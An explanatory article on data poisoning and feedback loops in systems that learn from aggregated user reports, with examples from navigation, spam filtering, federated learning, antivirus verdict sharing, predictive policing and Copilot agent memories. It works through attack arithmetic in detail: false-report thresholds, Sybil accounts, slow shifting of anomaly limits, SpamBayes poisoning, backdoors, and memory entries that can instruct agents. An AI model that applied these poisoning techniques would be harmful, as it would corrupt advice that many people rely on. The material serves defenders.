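# Data poisoning and feedback loops in advisory systems that learn from aggregated operational data

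## How a shared advisory system learns from the units it advises

An advisory system is a shared model, statistic or memory that many people or machines consult before they act, such as a navigation service, a spam filter or a coding assistant. Many of these systems learn from the same participants that consult them. For example, a phone that receives a route also sends back how long the drive took, and a reader who relies on a spam filter also corrects it. A unit is any participant that receives advice and returns data, such as a vehicle, a user account or an AI agent, and a report is whatever data it returns. Data poisoning means deliberately supplying data so that the system gives worse advice, or advice that suits the supplier. Bad reports also arrive without anyone intending harm. Because advice influences what units do next, a bad batch of reports can affect later batches.

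### One turn of the loop

A hypothetical delivery company has 1,000 vans that share a routing service. Sixty of them cross a bridge each hour. The true delay at the bridge is 4 minutes, and every van that crosses reports it accurately. The service averages the reports and diverts all the vans to another route if the average exceeds 10 minutes. On an ordinary day the average is 4 minutes, so the vans keep crossing.

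Units act and send reports; in this case, the units are vans crossing the bridge. The service checks the reports, at least for impossible values such as a delay of minus 3 minutes, then combines those that pass and learns from them. Here, learning only means replacing the old average with a new one, but in other systems it may mean retraining a large neural network. The service then sends out new advice, which affects the vans' next movements and therefore their next reports.

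Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, describes much the same loop for one of its models. Software on the user's side turns interactions into a signal, data pipelines carry the signal into training, and a fast deployment process delivers the updated model to users. Each cycle starts from billions of tokens (fragments of text a language model processes), and a new version comes out every five hours.

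A feedback loop forms when a system's advice influences the data it later learns from. Learning from reports is not enough to create one. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) borrow a distinction from dynamical systems between closed-loop systems, whose output returns as an input, and open-loop systems, whose output does not. A model that retrains on every new outcome, regardless of its earlier decisions, has memory but no feedback loop through its training data. The loop closes when the model's decisions determine which outcomes are recorded. For example, a lender learns about repayment only from people who received a loan. Pagan and colleagues identify five places where a decision can re-enter the system: which people turn up, what those people are like, which of their features the system observes, what outcome follows,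 and which data the model trains on.

The bridge has at least two of these. If the service diverts the fleet, traffic on the bridge falls and the delay may change. The diverted vans also stop reporting from the bridge, so the service no longer gets fresh evidence about it, accurate or not. This second effect is selective observation, in which the service receives data only from where its advice sent the units and misses errors elsewhere.

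Advice can make the next reports confirm or contradict the prediction behind it. Hardt (2026) points out in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that online recommendations can fulfil themselves because users click on what the model ranks highly. Traffic predictions, by contrast, can defeat themselves because drivers jam the recommended road. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call predictions that influence their own target "performative" and work out conditions under which repeated retraining stabilizes.

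### What the units send back

Reports come in four main kinds, and they differ a good deal in how easily anyone can check them.

Measurements are the simplest data for such a system to learn from. Google Maps uses them to predict arrival times, and *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes how it did so at the time. The model divides roads into segments averaging 50 to 100 metres and joins about 20 of them into a longer stretch. Every recorded drive over such a stretch becomes a training example, with the actual travel time in seconds as the correct answer. To make a prediction, the model also uses average speeds and times from the preceding 17 two-minute windows, and historical values averaged over 17 weeks. A false travel time could therefore affect the live figures for about half an hour, the historical ones for up to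 17 weeks (much diluted), and the trained model until a later training run corrects it. Derrow-Pinion and colleagues also mention, as a benefit, that good estimates let drivers avoid congested areas. This closes the feedback loop, because the predictions then affect the traffic the model learns from.

Labels and ratings record judgements. Gmail's spam filter learns from them, and Google describes it as machine learning powered by user feedback. When a user reports a message as spam or moves it to the spam folder, Google receives a copy and may analyse it, according to Google's *Report spam in Gmail*. A user's opinion of an email isn't subject to physical limits in the way a travel time is.

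Model updates are less familiar because device owners never see them. In federated learning, each unit uses its own data to compute changes to a shared model and sends only those changes to a server, which combines them. This definition comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Phone keyboards that predict the next word can learn this way without uploading what their owners type. This protects privacy but makes the updates harder to check, since the server receives a long list of numbers and not the typing that produced it.

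Written experience is the newest kind. Agents in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, store facts about a software project as memories for other agents to use. GitHub (2026) gives the example of an agent that notices, while reviewing code, that a version number must match in three files. The agent records this in a short statement, with a reason and the exact lines of code that support it. When another agent starts work on the project, the system adds the most recent memories to that agent's instructions, and the agent is supposed to check a memory's cited lines before relying on it. The feature has been on by default for individual paying subscribers since March 2026, and memories expire after 28 days, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026). However, the system encourages an agent that finds a memory valid and useful to store it again, which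 restarts the 28 days. A person can read a memory and compare it with the code, which is hardly possible with a model update. But a memory can also contain instructions to the agent that reads it.

### Why pool reports at all

The basic reason is statistical. Suppose for a moment that the vans' reports are not all exactly 4 minutes but scatter around the true delay with a standard deviation σ of 2 minutes. If the errors are independent, the variance of the sum of n reports is nσ². Averaging divides the sum by n and so the variance by n², which leaves σ²/n, and the typical error of the average is the square root of that:

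typical error = σ / √n

One van is typically off by 2 minutes, four vans together by 1 minute, and sixty by about 15 seconds. Each added report helps less than the one before, since halving the error always takes four times as many reports, but a fleet reaches an accuracy that no single driver could.

Pooling also makes rare events visible. If something goes wrong on one crossing in 1,000, a driver who crosses twice a day will see it about once in 500 working days and will probably think it was a fluke. The fleet makes 60 crossings an hour, so it encounters the problem about every 17 hours, often enough for the system to learn when it tends to happen.

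There is no such formula for written experience, but there is some evidence that pooling it helps. In a randomised comparison by GitHub, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had the shared memory and 83% when it did not. The gain was smaller for the code-review agent, whose comments received 77% positive feedback with the memory and 75% without it. GitHub was evaluating its own product, and developers may merge changes that are incorrect. Still, the results suggest that pooling can improve advice based on written experience as well as advice based on numerical averages.

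The formula assumes that the vans' errors are independent. If every van carries the same faulty clock, which adds 3 minutes, the average will be 3 minutes too high whether it covers 60 reports or 60,000. Partly shared errors also limit how much pooling helps. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two vans, the variance of the average is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), and the σ²ρ term does not shrink as more vans report. With ρ at 0.25, the typical error for sixty vans is about 1.02 minutes instead of 0.26, and adding more vans cannot bring it below 1 minute. Units that run the same software or follow the same advice are likely to share some errors, so the square-root rule is best treated as an upper limit on the benefit of pooling.

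Sharing also creates a common point of failure. When drivers plan for themselves, a van with a broken clock delays only its own deliveries. Once its reports enter the shared average, they affect the advice to all 1,000 vans, and if the average is wrong, the whole fleet takes the wrong road in the same hour. Independent drivers would probably make more mistakes, but they wouldn't all make the same one at once. The shared average also makes it easier to redirect the vans deliberately, because an attacker only has to change one number.

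### Faults, junk and attackers

Bad reports come from faults, junk and attacks. Faults include broken sensors, wrong clocks and software errors. Junk reports are genuine in form but do not measure what the system is trying to learn, such as the "delay" recorded when a driver stops for lunch on the approach to the bridge and leaves the trip running. Spam labels can also be junk. Google's help page advises users who signed up for a sender's messages and no longer want them to unsubscribe instead of reporting spam. A user who reports spam anyway supplies a label that means only that the messages are no longer wanted. Attackers choose their reports to influence the system's advice.

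The routing service cannot determine whether a report of 30 minutes came from a bad clock, a long lunch or a competitor. The source matters because each responds differently to countermeasures. After the operator installs a filter, a broken clock keeps making the same error, while an attacker looks for reports that get past the filter. An operator has to deal with all three sources, but most research on poisoning concerns only attackers, and Vassilev and colleagues explicitly exclude design and implementation flaws outside adversarial use from their taxonomy.

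An attacker may have one of three aims. The first, which the taxonomy calls availability poisoning, is to make the advice worse everywhere, perhaps until people stop using it. False delays scattered over the whole city would serve this aim. The damage is large enough that it usually shows up in ordinary measures of accuracy, though units may have acted on the advice by then. The second aim, in a targeted attack, is to change the advice in a few chosen cases and leave the rest intact. A competitor who wants the vans off this one bridge has no reason to spoil the routes in the suburbs, so the service's overall accuracy would hardly change. Vassilev and colleagues regard targeted attacks as notoriously hard to defend against.

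The remaining aim is to plant a hidden trigger, or backdoor. The model behaves normally until its input contains a pattern that the attacker planted during training, and then it gives the attacker's answer. Backdoors are the only attacks in the taxonomy that require influence over both the training data and the later input. They also require a system complex enough to store a conditional rule. A neural network or a text memory can store one, but the plain average at the bridge cannot.

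How much an attacker can achieve depends partly on how much they know about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, which at the bridge would include the plain average and the 10-minute threshold. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows next to nothing and can at most send queries and see the answers. Gray-box attacks lie in between. The white-box assumption is often unrealistic, but it lets defenders test against the worst case. Secrecy is particularly unreliable in a shared advisory system because an attacker who takes part as a unit receives the advice like everyone else and can watch how it responds.

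The attacker's degree of control matters at least as much. The basic measure is the poisoned share, the fraction of reports or units that the attacker controls. An attacker with one van can try to raise this share by posing as many vans, which is called a Sybil attack. Some systems use permissions to limit who can contribute. Copilot stores memories about a project only in response to actions by contributors with permission to change its code, whereas anyone with a Gmail account can report spam. The attacker may also control only part of each report. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker supplies the examples but somebody else labels them. The nearest equivalent at the bridge would be to drive a real van across very slowly and let the service's own clock record the delay, making the report accurate but misleading. Federated learning gives the attacker more room because a unit can send any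 update, whether or not it is based on real data, which allows an attack called model poisoning.

The taxonomy places poisoning in the training stage, before a model goes into use, but a system that keeps learning from operations is still being trained while in use. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, use the term live data poisoning for manipulating a deployed application through the user feedback, retrieved documents and telemetry (automatic records of how well its actions worked) it continues to take in. An attacker can send some reports, see how the advice changes and adjust the next ones. With a new model every five hours, they get nearly five attempts a day.

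## Faulty reports, junk data and fake units

### Errors nobody intends

A sensor can fail and keep sending its last reading. A software update can change the unit of reported times from minutes to seconds. A phone with a weak signal may send the same report several times because it received no confirmation, and a user in a hurry may press the wrong button. These errors can all occur without an attacker, and some distort a shared average far more than others.

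A change of units is among the worst reporting faults. The true delay at the bridge is 4 minutes, so a van that reports in seconds instead of minutes sends 240. If one of the sixty vans that cross in an hour does this, the average rises to (59 × 4 + 240) / 60, or 7.9 minutes. If two do, it rises to 11.9 minutes, which is over the 10-minute threshold, and the service diverts the whole fleet.

Duplicates are harder to notice. If every report arrives twice, the average doesn't change, but the service counts 120 reports and overestimates its accuracy. The square-root rule gives a typical error of 11 seconds, while the real figure is still about 15. Uneven duplication is worse because it gives one van extra weight in the average. If a driver stops for lunch on the approach and the trip records a delay of 30 minutes, a single copy of that report raises the average to 4.4 minutes. If the phone keeps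 resending the report until the service holds 18 copies, the average reaches 10.1 minutes.

Random errors largely cancel in a large pool, but errors that many vans share do not. If a share s of the vans runs a faulty version of the firmware (the software built into a device) that adds b minutes to each trip, the average is s × b minutes too high, however large the fleet. A version that adds 10 minutes would close the bridge once it ran on 37 of the sixty vans. If an operator installs it gradually, the average will rise as more vans run it, which will look much like worsening traffic. Comparing old and new versions on the same bridge in the same hour would distinguish the fault from real traffic, provided each report records its firmware version.

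### How much error learning can tolerate

Similar arithmetic applies to labels. Suppose users sort messages into spam and legitimate mail, and each label is wrong with probability η, independently of everything else. Learning theorists call this classification noise. The textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* derives how it distorts what the system sees:

observed share = η + (1 − 2η) × true share

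If 90% of a sender's messages are spam and users mislabel 20% of them at random, 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 74%, will be labeled spam. If the operator knows the mislabeling rate, η, the same formula can be solved for the true 90%. The operator seldom knows η, but the chapter describes a method that tries a range of values and keeps the rule that performs best.

This correction works for any η below one half. At one half, the factor (1 − 2η) is zero and every label is as likely to be wrong as right. Near that limit the system needs much more data, because dividing by a small factor also magnifies the sampling error. When η is 0.4, the error is five times larger, so the system needs roughly 25 times as many labels for the same precision. A large service can often collect that many, so careless users are less of a threat than one might expect from how many there are.

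Errors that someone chooses are a different matter. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, a paper that appeared in its journal version in 1993, let an adversary replace each example with probability β. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows both the correct rule and the current state of the learning program. They proved that a learner that wants an error rate below ε must have

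β < ε / (1 + ε)

For 90% accuracy, ε is 0.1 and the bound is 9.1%. The bound holds for every learning method, no matter how much data or computing time is available.

The proof constructs two situations that the learner cannot tell apart. In both, most spam consists of advertisements and most legitimate mail of personal letters, but there are also two rare types of message, U and W. In the first situation U is spam and W is legitimate, and in the second the labels are swapped. The rare type makes up a fraction ε of its class. In the first situation, genuine U messages make up (1 − β)ε of the spam examples, and the adversary uses its share β to insert W messages. If β equals (1 − β)ε, U and W appear equally often among them. In the second situation the adversary inserts U messages instead, and the spam examples look the same. The adversary does the same to the legitimate examples. The learner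 has to guess, and a wrong guess gives it an error of ε. Solving β = (1 − β)ε for β gives the bound.

This is a worst case, because the proof also assumes a mixture of messages that suits the adversary. Kearns and Li further prove that if β is below ε/4, any rule that comes close to minimizing its disagreements with a large enough sample will have an error below ε, although finding such a rule may take an impractical amount of computation. A learner can therefore, in principle, reach 90% accuracy with just under 2.5% malicious examples, but it is never guaranteed to reach it with 9.1%.

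They also found that a learner tolerates far fewer errors when it receives only one kind of example, which is roughly the position of a service that records complaints but never satisfaction. For rules that require several out of n yes-or-no features to be present together, the tolerable rate of malicious errors is then below ε/(n − 1). With 11 features and a target error of 10%, that is below 1%. With only one kind of example, the ε/(1 + ε) limit also applies to random label noise, which is otherwise tolerable up to one half.

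Kearns and Li meant this pessimistic model to cover broken equipment too. They argued that hardware faults may be rare but still corrupt the data unpredictably, sometimes in bursts, so it is hard to justify assuming simple random errors. The contrast between random and adversarial noise remains standard. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) restates that learners can reach arbitrarily high accuracy under random label noise, while in several adversarial models the noise rate is essentially a lower bound on the error.

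### When the attacker cares about one case

These bounds concern average error over all cases. A competitor who wants the vans off one bridge needs to change only one answer, which can take a much smaller share of poisoned data. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who sees the whole training sample, knows the target case and its correct answer, and may then alter a fraction η of the examples.

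Their simplest illustration is a learner that must predict the next toss of a coin. Suppose the coin is fair and the learner has seen 10,000 tosses. No learner can get its error below 50%. If the learner predicts whichever side has come up more often, an attacker who can alter 100 tosses, or 1%, can nearly always tip the majority to the wrong side, because the number of heads usually lies within 100 of 5,000. The error then rises to about 98%. Hanneke and colleagues had already shown that every deterministic learner, meaning one that always gives the same answer to the same data, has this weakness when no available rule fits the data perfectly.

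The remedy is to randomize the learner's predictions. If the learner predicts heads with a probability that rises gradually with the share of heads, altering 1% of the tosses changes that probability only slightly. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that the best achievable excess error over what clean data would allow grows as √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible the learner's rules are by the largest number of cases they can label in every possible combination. The guarantee holds even if the attacker sees the learner's random numbers.

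Ignoring constants, a poisoned share of 1% allows an excess error of about 10 percentage points when d is 1 and about 50 when d is 25. The error grows with d because an attacker can concentrate false reports. If reports are spread evenly over 25 unrelated roads, an attacker with 1% of all reports can put them all on one road and control a quarter of the evidence about it. Collecting more data does not remove the problem, because the number of poisoned reports grows with the sample. Few real attackers will know as much as this one, so the result is best read as a limit on what an operator can promise.

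### Eight false reports

Manipulating the bridge's plain average takes no such sophistication. Suppose sixty vans report the true delay of 4 minutes, for a total of 240, and a competitor adds eight false reports of 60 minutes, for another 480. The average rises to 720 / 68, or 10.6 minutes, and the service closes the route. With seven false reports, the average would be 660 / 67, or 9.9 minutes, and the route would stay open.

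In general, with n honest reports of μ minutes and a threshold of T, an attacker who reports x minutes each time needs more than

n(T − μ) / (x − T)

false reports. A bolder lie requires fewer of them:

| Size of each false report | Number needed | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 | 55% |
| 30 minutes | 19 | 24% |
| 60 minutes | 8 | 12% |
| 120 minutes | 4 | 6% |
| 371 minutes | 1 | 2% |

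An average's exposure therefore depends on more than the share of reports that are poisoned. Limiting reports to plausible values helps a good deal, since with a 30-minute cap the attacker needs 19 reports instead of one. Replacing the average with a median would help more, because eight high values among 68 leave the middle value at 4 minutes.

The formula also shows that quiet roads are easier targets. If only six vans cross in an hour at night, adding one false report of 60 minutes brings the average to 12. An attacker who takes over existing vans shifts the average slightly more than one who adds the same number of new ones, because each takeover also removes an honest report. Taking over seven of sixty vans brings the average to 10.5.

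### One attacker, many accounts

In most open services, one person with eight accounts can file eight false reports that appear to come from eight different drivers. Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper about networks of computers that share work, that a system cannot practically prevent this without a central authority to vouch for identities.

He goes through the available substitutes. The system can require each newcomer to solve a computational puzzle to prove it is a separate machine, but the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant. If the attacker's server is 100 times as powerful as the oldest phone the service accepts, it can pass as 100 phones. The system must also test everyone at the same time, or one machine can solve the puzzles in turn and collect unlimited identities. Letting existing members vouch for new ones also fails, because if q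 vouchers are enough for admission, an attacker with q identities can admit as many more as it likes.

If a system works as long as no more than a fraction φ of its identities are faulty, and each attacker can present g identities, it tolerates only a fraction φ/g of faulty participants. For example, a service that can tolerate 10% false accounts can tolerate only 1.25% dishonest users if each can open eight accounts.

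The delivery company is fairly well placed here because it owns its vans and can issue each one a cryptographic key, so an attacker would need to steal eight keys. A public navigation service has no list of genuine drivers. It can usually only make identities expensive, for example by tying them to phone numbers, which creates a market for them. *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview by a Google researcher (Bursztein, 2018), calls limits per account or internet address a major driver of black-market forums that trade in both. Detecting fake accounts from their behaviour is a separate task, but if a service simply counts accounts, an attacker can in effect buy influence over its advice.

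### Ninety-nine phones in a cart

In February 2020 the Berlin artist Simon Weckert published a video of something close to the bridge attack. He loaded 99 second-hand phones, all running Google Maps, into a small handcart and had it pulled through the streets at walking pace. The streets turned from green to red on the map. One of the false jams appeared on a main bridge across the river Spree, according to The Guardian's *Berlin artist uses 99 phones to trick Google into traffic jam alert* (2020).

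Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020) adds details from an interview Weckert gave to a German newspaper. Each phone had its own SIM card and was actively navigating. The jam appeared only while the cart was moving along an empty street. If a single car drove past at normal speed, the map showed normal traffic again.

That last detail suggests that Google was not taking a plain average over phones. With 99 phones at 5 km/h and one at 50, the average is still only 5.5 km/h. Google may have given more weight to fast vehicles, since nobody can drive at 50 km/h through a jam, or it may have partly discounted the cluster of phones as suspicious. Either way, one accurate report outweighed 99 misleading ones, so the attack worked only when there were no accurate reports. On a real street, a false jam could help prevent such reports by diverting the drivers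 whose speed would have corrected it.

This account comes from Weckert himself. Android Authority initially pointed out that the video might be a ruse, although an engineer on Google Maps wrote that he believed the trick was possible. Google replied good-humouredly that it could tell cars from motorcycles in some regions but had not yet worked out wagons. It is unknown how many drivers changed their route. The case is useful because each phone really was on that street, moving at the recorded speed. Only the conclusion that 99 phones meant many vehicles was false, so a check for impossible values would have found nothing wrong.

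### Spam filters that learn from spam

Correct data can mislead a spam filter in a similar way. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). They assumed that an organization periodically retrains the filter on everyone's incoming mail. Their attacker could write the text of messages but not the technical headers, and the organization correctly labelled every attack message as spam.

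SpamBayes scores each word by dividing its frequency in spam by the sum of its frequencies in spam and in legitimate mail, with a correction for rare words that is omitted here. In a hypothetical training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, a word that occurs in 2 spam and 20 legitimate messages scores 0.09, so it counts as a sign of legitimate mail. If 101 new spam messages all contain the word, its score rises to 0.83. A more common word, found in 10 spam and 100 legitimate messages, starts at the same score but rises only to 0.52. The filter combines the scores of the most informative words in a message, so legitimate mail starts to look like spam once enough ordinary words have high scores.

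Nelson and colleagues filled their attack messages with very large numbers of ordinary words and tested the attack on a public collection of about 92,000 emails. An attacker who controlled 1% of a 10,000-message training set, half of it spam, made the spam filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Most users would switch off such a filter, which may be the spammer's goal.

The 1% figure counts messages and understates how much text the attacker supplied, because the attack messages were extremely long, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledge. At 2% of the messages, the most effective realistic version contained about 6.4 times as many words as the whole original training set. As with the 371-minute report at the bridge, the learning rule set no limit on how much weight a few contributions could carry.

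A second experiment tested a more targeted attack, in which the attacker wanted to block one particular email, such as a rival's bid for a contract, and could guess some of its wording. Nelson and colleagues chose 20 legitimate emails as targets and trained the filter on 5,000 messages plus 300 attack messages. When the attacker guessed only 30% of a target's words, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. With only 20 targets, the percentages are rough. The attack messages could be much shorter than those in the first attack and would probably have disturbed little other mail, so the organization would have had less to notice.

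SpamBayes is old, and modern filters combine many more signals, but attackers have kept trying to influence the training data. Bursztein reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly mislabel large amounts of spam as "not spam" so that Gmail's filter will let their mail through, and that Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. This is good evidence that attackers thought user feedback was worth poisoning. It is weaker evidence of how well the poisoning worked, because he gives no figures on how far any attempt moved the filter.

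### Copied verdicts

Pooling can also turn one wrong report into what looks like broad agreement. Antivirus companies share suspicious files and their verdicts on them, partly through VirusTotal, a Google service that collects both. A Reuters report of August 2015, carried by iTnews under the headline *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, describes an experiment that the Russian company Kaspersky Lab made public in 2010. Someone created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that Kaspersky considered them malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 companies had declared all ten dangerous. Reuters says Kaspersky created the files, while KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a security news site, says a German computer magazine did.

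The 14 verdicts were weak evidence because they were not independent. If each company had a 1% chance of wrongly condemning a file and decided independently, the chance of all 14 being wrong would be 1 in 10²⁸, but if 13 of them copied the first, it would be 1 in 100. An advisory system that counts agreeing sources without accounting for copying will be far too confident. Boris Sharov, the head of Kaspersky's competitor Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity that his company had run a similar test. It sent a testing laboratory slightly modified clean files and said openly that they were clean. Seven products flagged them as malicious, and a week later half of the products did.

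A much more serious allegation came from two anonymous former Kaspersky employees. They told Reuters that for more than ten years, and most heavily between 2009 and 2013, the company had secretly tricked Microsoft, AVG, Avast and other rivals into flagging legitimate files as malicious. They said it added malicious code to a common program and submitted the altered file anonymously, so that a rival's software that flagged the altered file would also flag the original if the two looked similar enough. The company denied ever running such a campaign and said it had itself been a victim in November 2012. Its chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky (2015), called the allegations false in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* and mocked the use of unnamed informants. Sharov also doubted the allegations.

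Nobody has proved who was responsible, but the evidence that somebody used the method is stronger. Dennis Batchelder, then head of anti-malware research at Microsoft, said that in March 2013 his company's software had quarantined legitimate printer code because it resembled a doctored copy. His team then found thousands of good files that someone had altered to look malicious. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer case. AVG's former technology chief described waves of bad samples, usually four a year, over about four years.

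Microsoft was arguably right to flag the doctored printer file, since it did contain bad code. The mistake was applying the same verdict to a similar file. Security executives told Reuters that by 2015 wrongly flagged files had become much less of a problem, partly because companies had become less willing to trust a competitor's verdict and were spending more on their own checks. Those checks offset some of the savings that made sharing attractive.

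### Moving the normal range slowly

A service that rejects unusual values would block the eight reports of 60 minutes. But the service has to learn what is usual, and if it learns this from the reports, an attacker can shift the limit before sending extreme values. Researchers studied this kind of poisoning early on. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* lists 2009 work by Rubinstein and colleagues among the earlier studies, which dealt only with simple anomaly detectors, programs that learn a normal pattern and flag departures from it.

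Suppose the honest reports at the bridge average 4 minutes with a standard deviation of 2. Each hour the service accepts only reports up to three standard deviations above the previous hour's average, and it calculates both figures from the reports it accepted. The first limit is 4 + 3 × 2, or 10 minutes. Eight fake vans each report just under 10, which raises the average to 4.7 minutes. The wider spread of accepted reports also raises the standard deviation, so the next limit is 12.8 minutes. The fake vans then report just under each new limit. By the tenth hour they can report 32 minutes. In the seventeenth they report 58, the average passes 10, and the bridge closes.

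Whether this works depends on the poisoned share, α. If the false reports lie d minutes above the true delay, they raise the average by αd, and the variance of all accepted reports becomes (1 − α)σ² + α(1 − α)d². The next limit, measured from the true delay, is therefore

αd + 3√[(1 − α)σ² + α(1 − α)d²]

The attack stalls when this equals d, because the attacker can then go no higher. Solving for d gives

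d = 3σ / √(1 − 10α)

As α approaches one tenth, d grows without bound. Six fake vans beside sixty honest ones make up 9.1% of the total. Their reports level off at about 24 minutes and the average at 5.8, well short of the threshold. Seven make up 10.4% and can eventually push the average to any level. Above one tenth, the honest reports still pull the average back every hour, but not by enough to stop it rising.

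Each step is hard to tell from chance. After the first hour the average rises by 16 to 32 seconds each hour, whereas the averages of two ordinary hours typically differ by about 22 seconds. Disguising the attack this way takes seventeen hours of continuous false reporting. Anyone who plotted the averages would probably notice the steady rise, but this check compares each report only with the hour before. A fixed limit would stop the attack, but it would also reject honest reports if roadworks lengthened the delay.

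## How feedback loops amplify errors

False reports that get the bridge marked as closed do limited damage if honest reports correct the average an hour later. The damage is much greater if the closure also stops vans from sending those honest reports. A feedback loop can also preserve or enlarge an error when a system treats its own earlier answers as evidence, or when its advice changes the outcome it was meant to predict. These loops can arise without an attacker, although an attacker can exploit them.

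### Patrols that follow their own records

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied selective observation in software that advises police where to patrol. In their simplest model, one officer visits one of two areas each day. The software picks the area at random, with each area's chance proportional to its number of recorded incidents. If the officer finds a crime, the software adds it to that area's record. Ideally, an area with 30% of the crime would get 30% of the visits.

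This process is equivalent to drawing balls from an urn in which red balls represent incidents in A and black balls represent incidents in B. Each day the software draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the software adds another ball of the same color.

Suppose both areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each color. The first ball added is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn holds two red balls and one black, so the next ball has a 2/3 chance of being red. After two additions, the urn is equally likely to hold three red and one black, two of each, or one red and three black. Every possible split remains equally likely however many balls are added. The officer may therefore end up spending 90% of the time in A, or 10%, even though both areas have the same crime rate.

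With n_r red and n_b black balls at the start, the long-run share of red, x, follows a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

x^(n_r − 1) × (1 − x)^(n_b − 1)

If there are 10 of each at the start, the final share is typically within 11 percentage points of 50%. The share settles because each new ball changes the proportions less than the one before, not because the software has learned the crime rates. How widely the outcome can vary depends only on the starting records.

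This makes early records an attractive target. When the crime rates are equal, the probability that the next ball added is red equals red's current share of the urn, so on average the share doesn't change. Someone who adds ten false entries for A to an urn of 10 and 10 raises A's share from 1/2 to 2/3, and the expected share stays at 2/3 however many entries follow. A will end up with more than half the visits in 97% of cases. If the officer chose areas by tossing a coin instead, 10,000 further entries would bring A's expected share back down to 50.05%. The same ten false entries would raise A's share by only a quarter of a percentage point if they were added later, when the urn already held 1,000 balls of each color.

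Unequal crime rates lead to a different problem. If officers find a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, B should get 52.4% of the visits. When A's share of the balls is x, the probability that the next ball to enter is A's is

0.10x / [0.10x + 0.11(1 − x)]

The denominator is above 0.10 as long as B has any balls, so this probability is below x. A's share therefore tends to fall, whatever its current level. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run it falls to zero and the officer visits only B.

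However, this long-run effect can take a very long time to appear. Ignoring chance, an urn that starts with 10 balls of each color needs about 30,000 entries before B gets even two thirds of the visits, which would take nearly 800 years at one visit a day. For areas this similar, the random effect of early records matters much more in practice. If B's rate were twice A's, B would get 90% of the visits after only about 900 entries, even though it should get only 67%.

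Forgetting old records can speed up a feedback loop, because old records no longer accumulate and slow it down. In one simulation of police patrols, Ensign and colleagues removed each recorded incident with a probability of 1% a day. They modelled two districts of Oakland, California. The first had 609 past incidents and an estimated 3.69 drug-use incidents a day, and the second had 379 and 2.82. In proportion to its estimated drug use, the first district should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but its share moved towards 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

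Reports from residents soften the effect because they arrive wherever the officer goes. Suppose they reflect the true rates, λ_A and λ_B, and the software gives them the same weight as the officer's own finds. A's share then settles where its share of new entries equals its share of existing ones:

x = λ_A(1 + x) / [λ_A(1 + x) + λ_B(2 − x)]

With rates of 10% and 11%, A gets 46.4% of the visits instead of the correct 47.6%. With rates of 10% and 30%, it gets 17.7% instead of 25%. Independent reports therefore prevent the worst outcome but leave a bias towards the busier area. The software probably does worse in practice, because these figures assume that residents report crime equally well everywhere and that patrols do not affect how much they report.

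Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the records before the software learns from them. If the officer goes to A 90% of the time, the software should drop 90% of the incidents found there and 10% of those found in B. If 10% of visits to either area find an incident, and the officer makes 900 visits to A and 100 to B, the officer will record about 90 incidents in A and 10 in B, and the correction will keep about 9 of each. Instead of discarding about 82 of the 100 records, a service can keep them all and divide each area's count by its share of visits, which gives about 100 for both areas. Survey statisticians have used this method, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, since 1952.

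They tried the correction on a version of PredPol, a commercial program that assumes each crime makes others nearby more likely, as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. Over a simulated year, the uncorrected predictions fluctuated widely and did not settle on the right ratio, while the corrected ones fluctuated noisily around it. This evidence comes from simulation and depends on officers finding crime at the true rate. The correction also requires some visits to every area, because no weighting can recover information about a place that nobody visits.

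### Learning from the system's own answers

Even a system that collects data widely can reinforce its own errors if some of the data are its own output. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of a program that learns to tag photographs from tagged images on the internet. Some users post new photos that the program has tagged, and the next version learns from these tags along with human ones. Google researchers had already worried that their translation model would train on its own translations, and began to watermark its output.

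Taori and Hashimoto model a feedback loop in which each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current program. They track one statistic, such as the share of images labelled "nurse". The calibration error, δ, is the largest possible difference between the program's output and its training data on that statistic.

A simple case shows how the error accumulates. If the training data are already off by b and the program always adds δ, its labels are off by b + δ. New human labels are not off at all. The error in the data stops growing when

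b = [k / (m + k)] × (b + δ)

which gives b = (k/m)δ. The program's own labels are then off by b + δ, or

[(m + k) / m] × δ

Taori and Hashimoto prove that the expected error never exceeds this amount, as long as the calibration error does not rise as the dataset grows and the kinds of images stay the same. With 100 human labels and 900 program labels per round, a calibration error of 1 percentage point can grow to at most 10 percentage points. If there are no new human labels, m is zero and the formula sets no limit.

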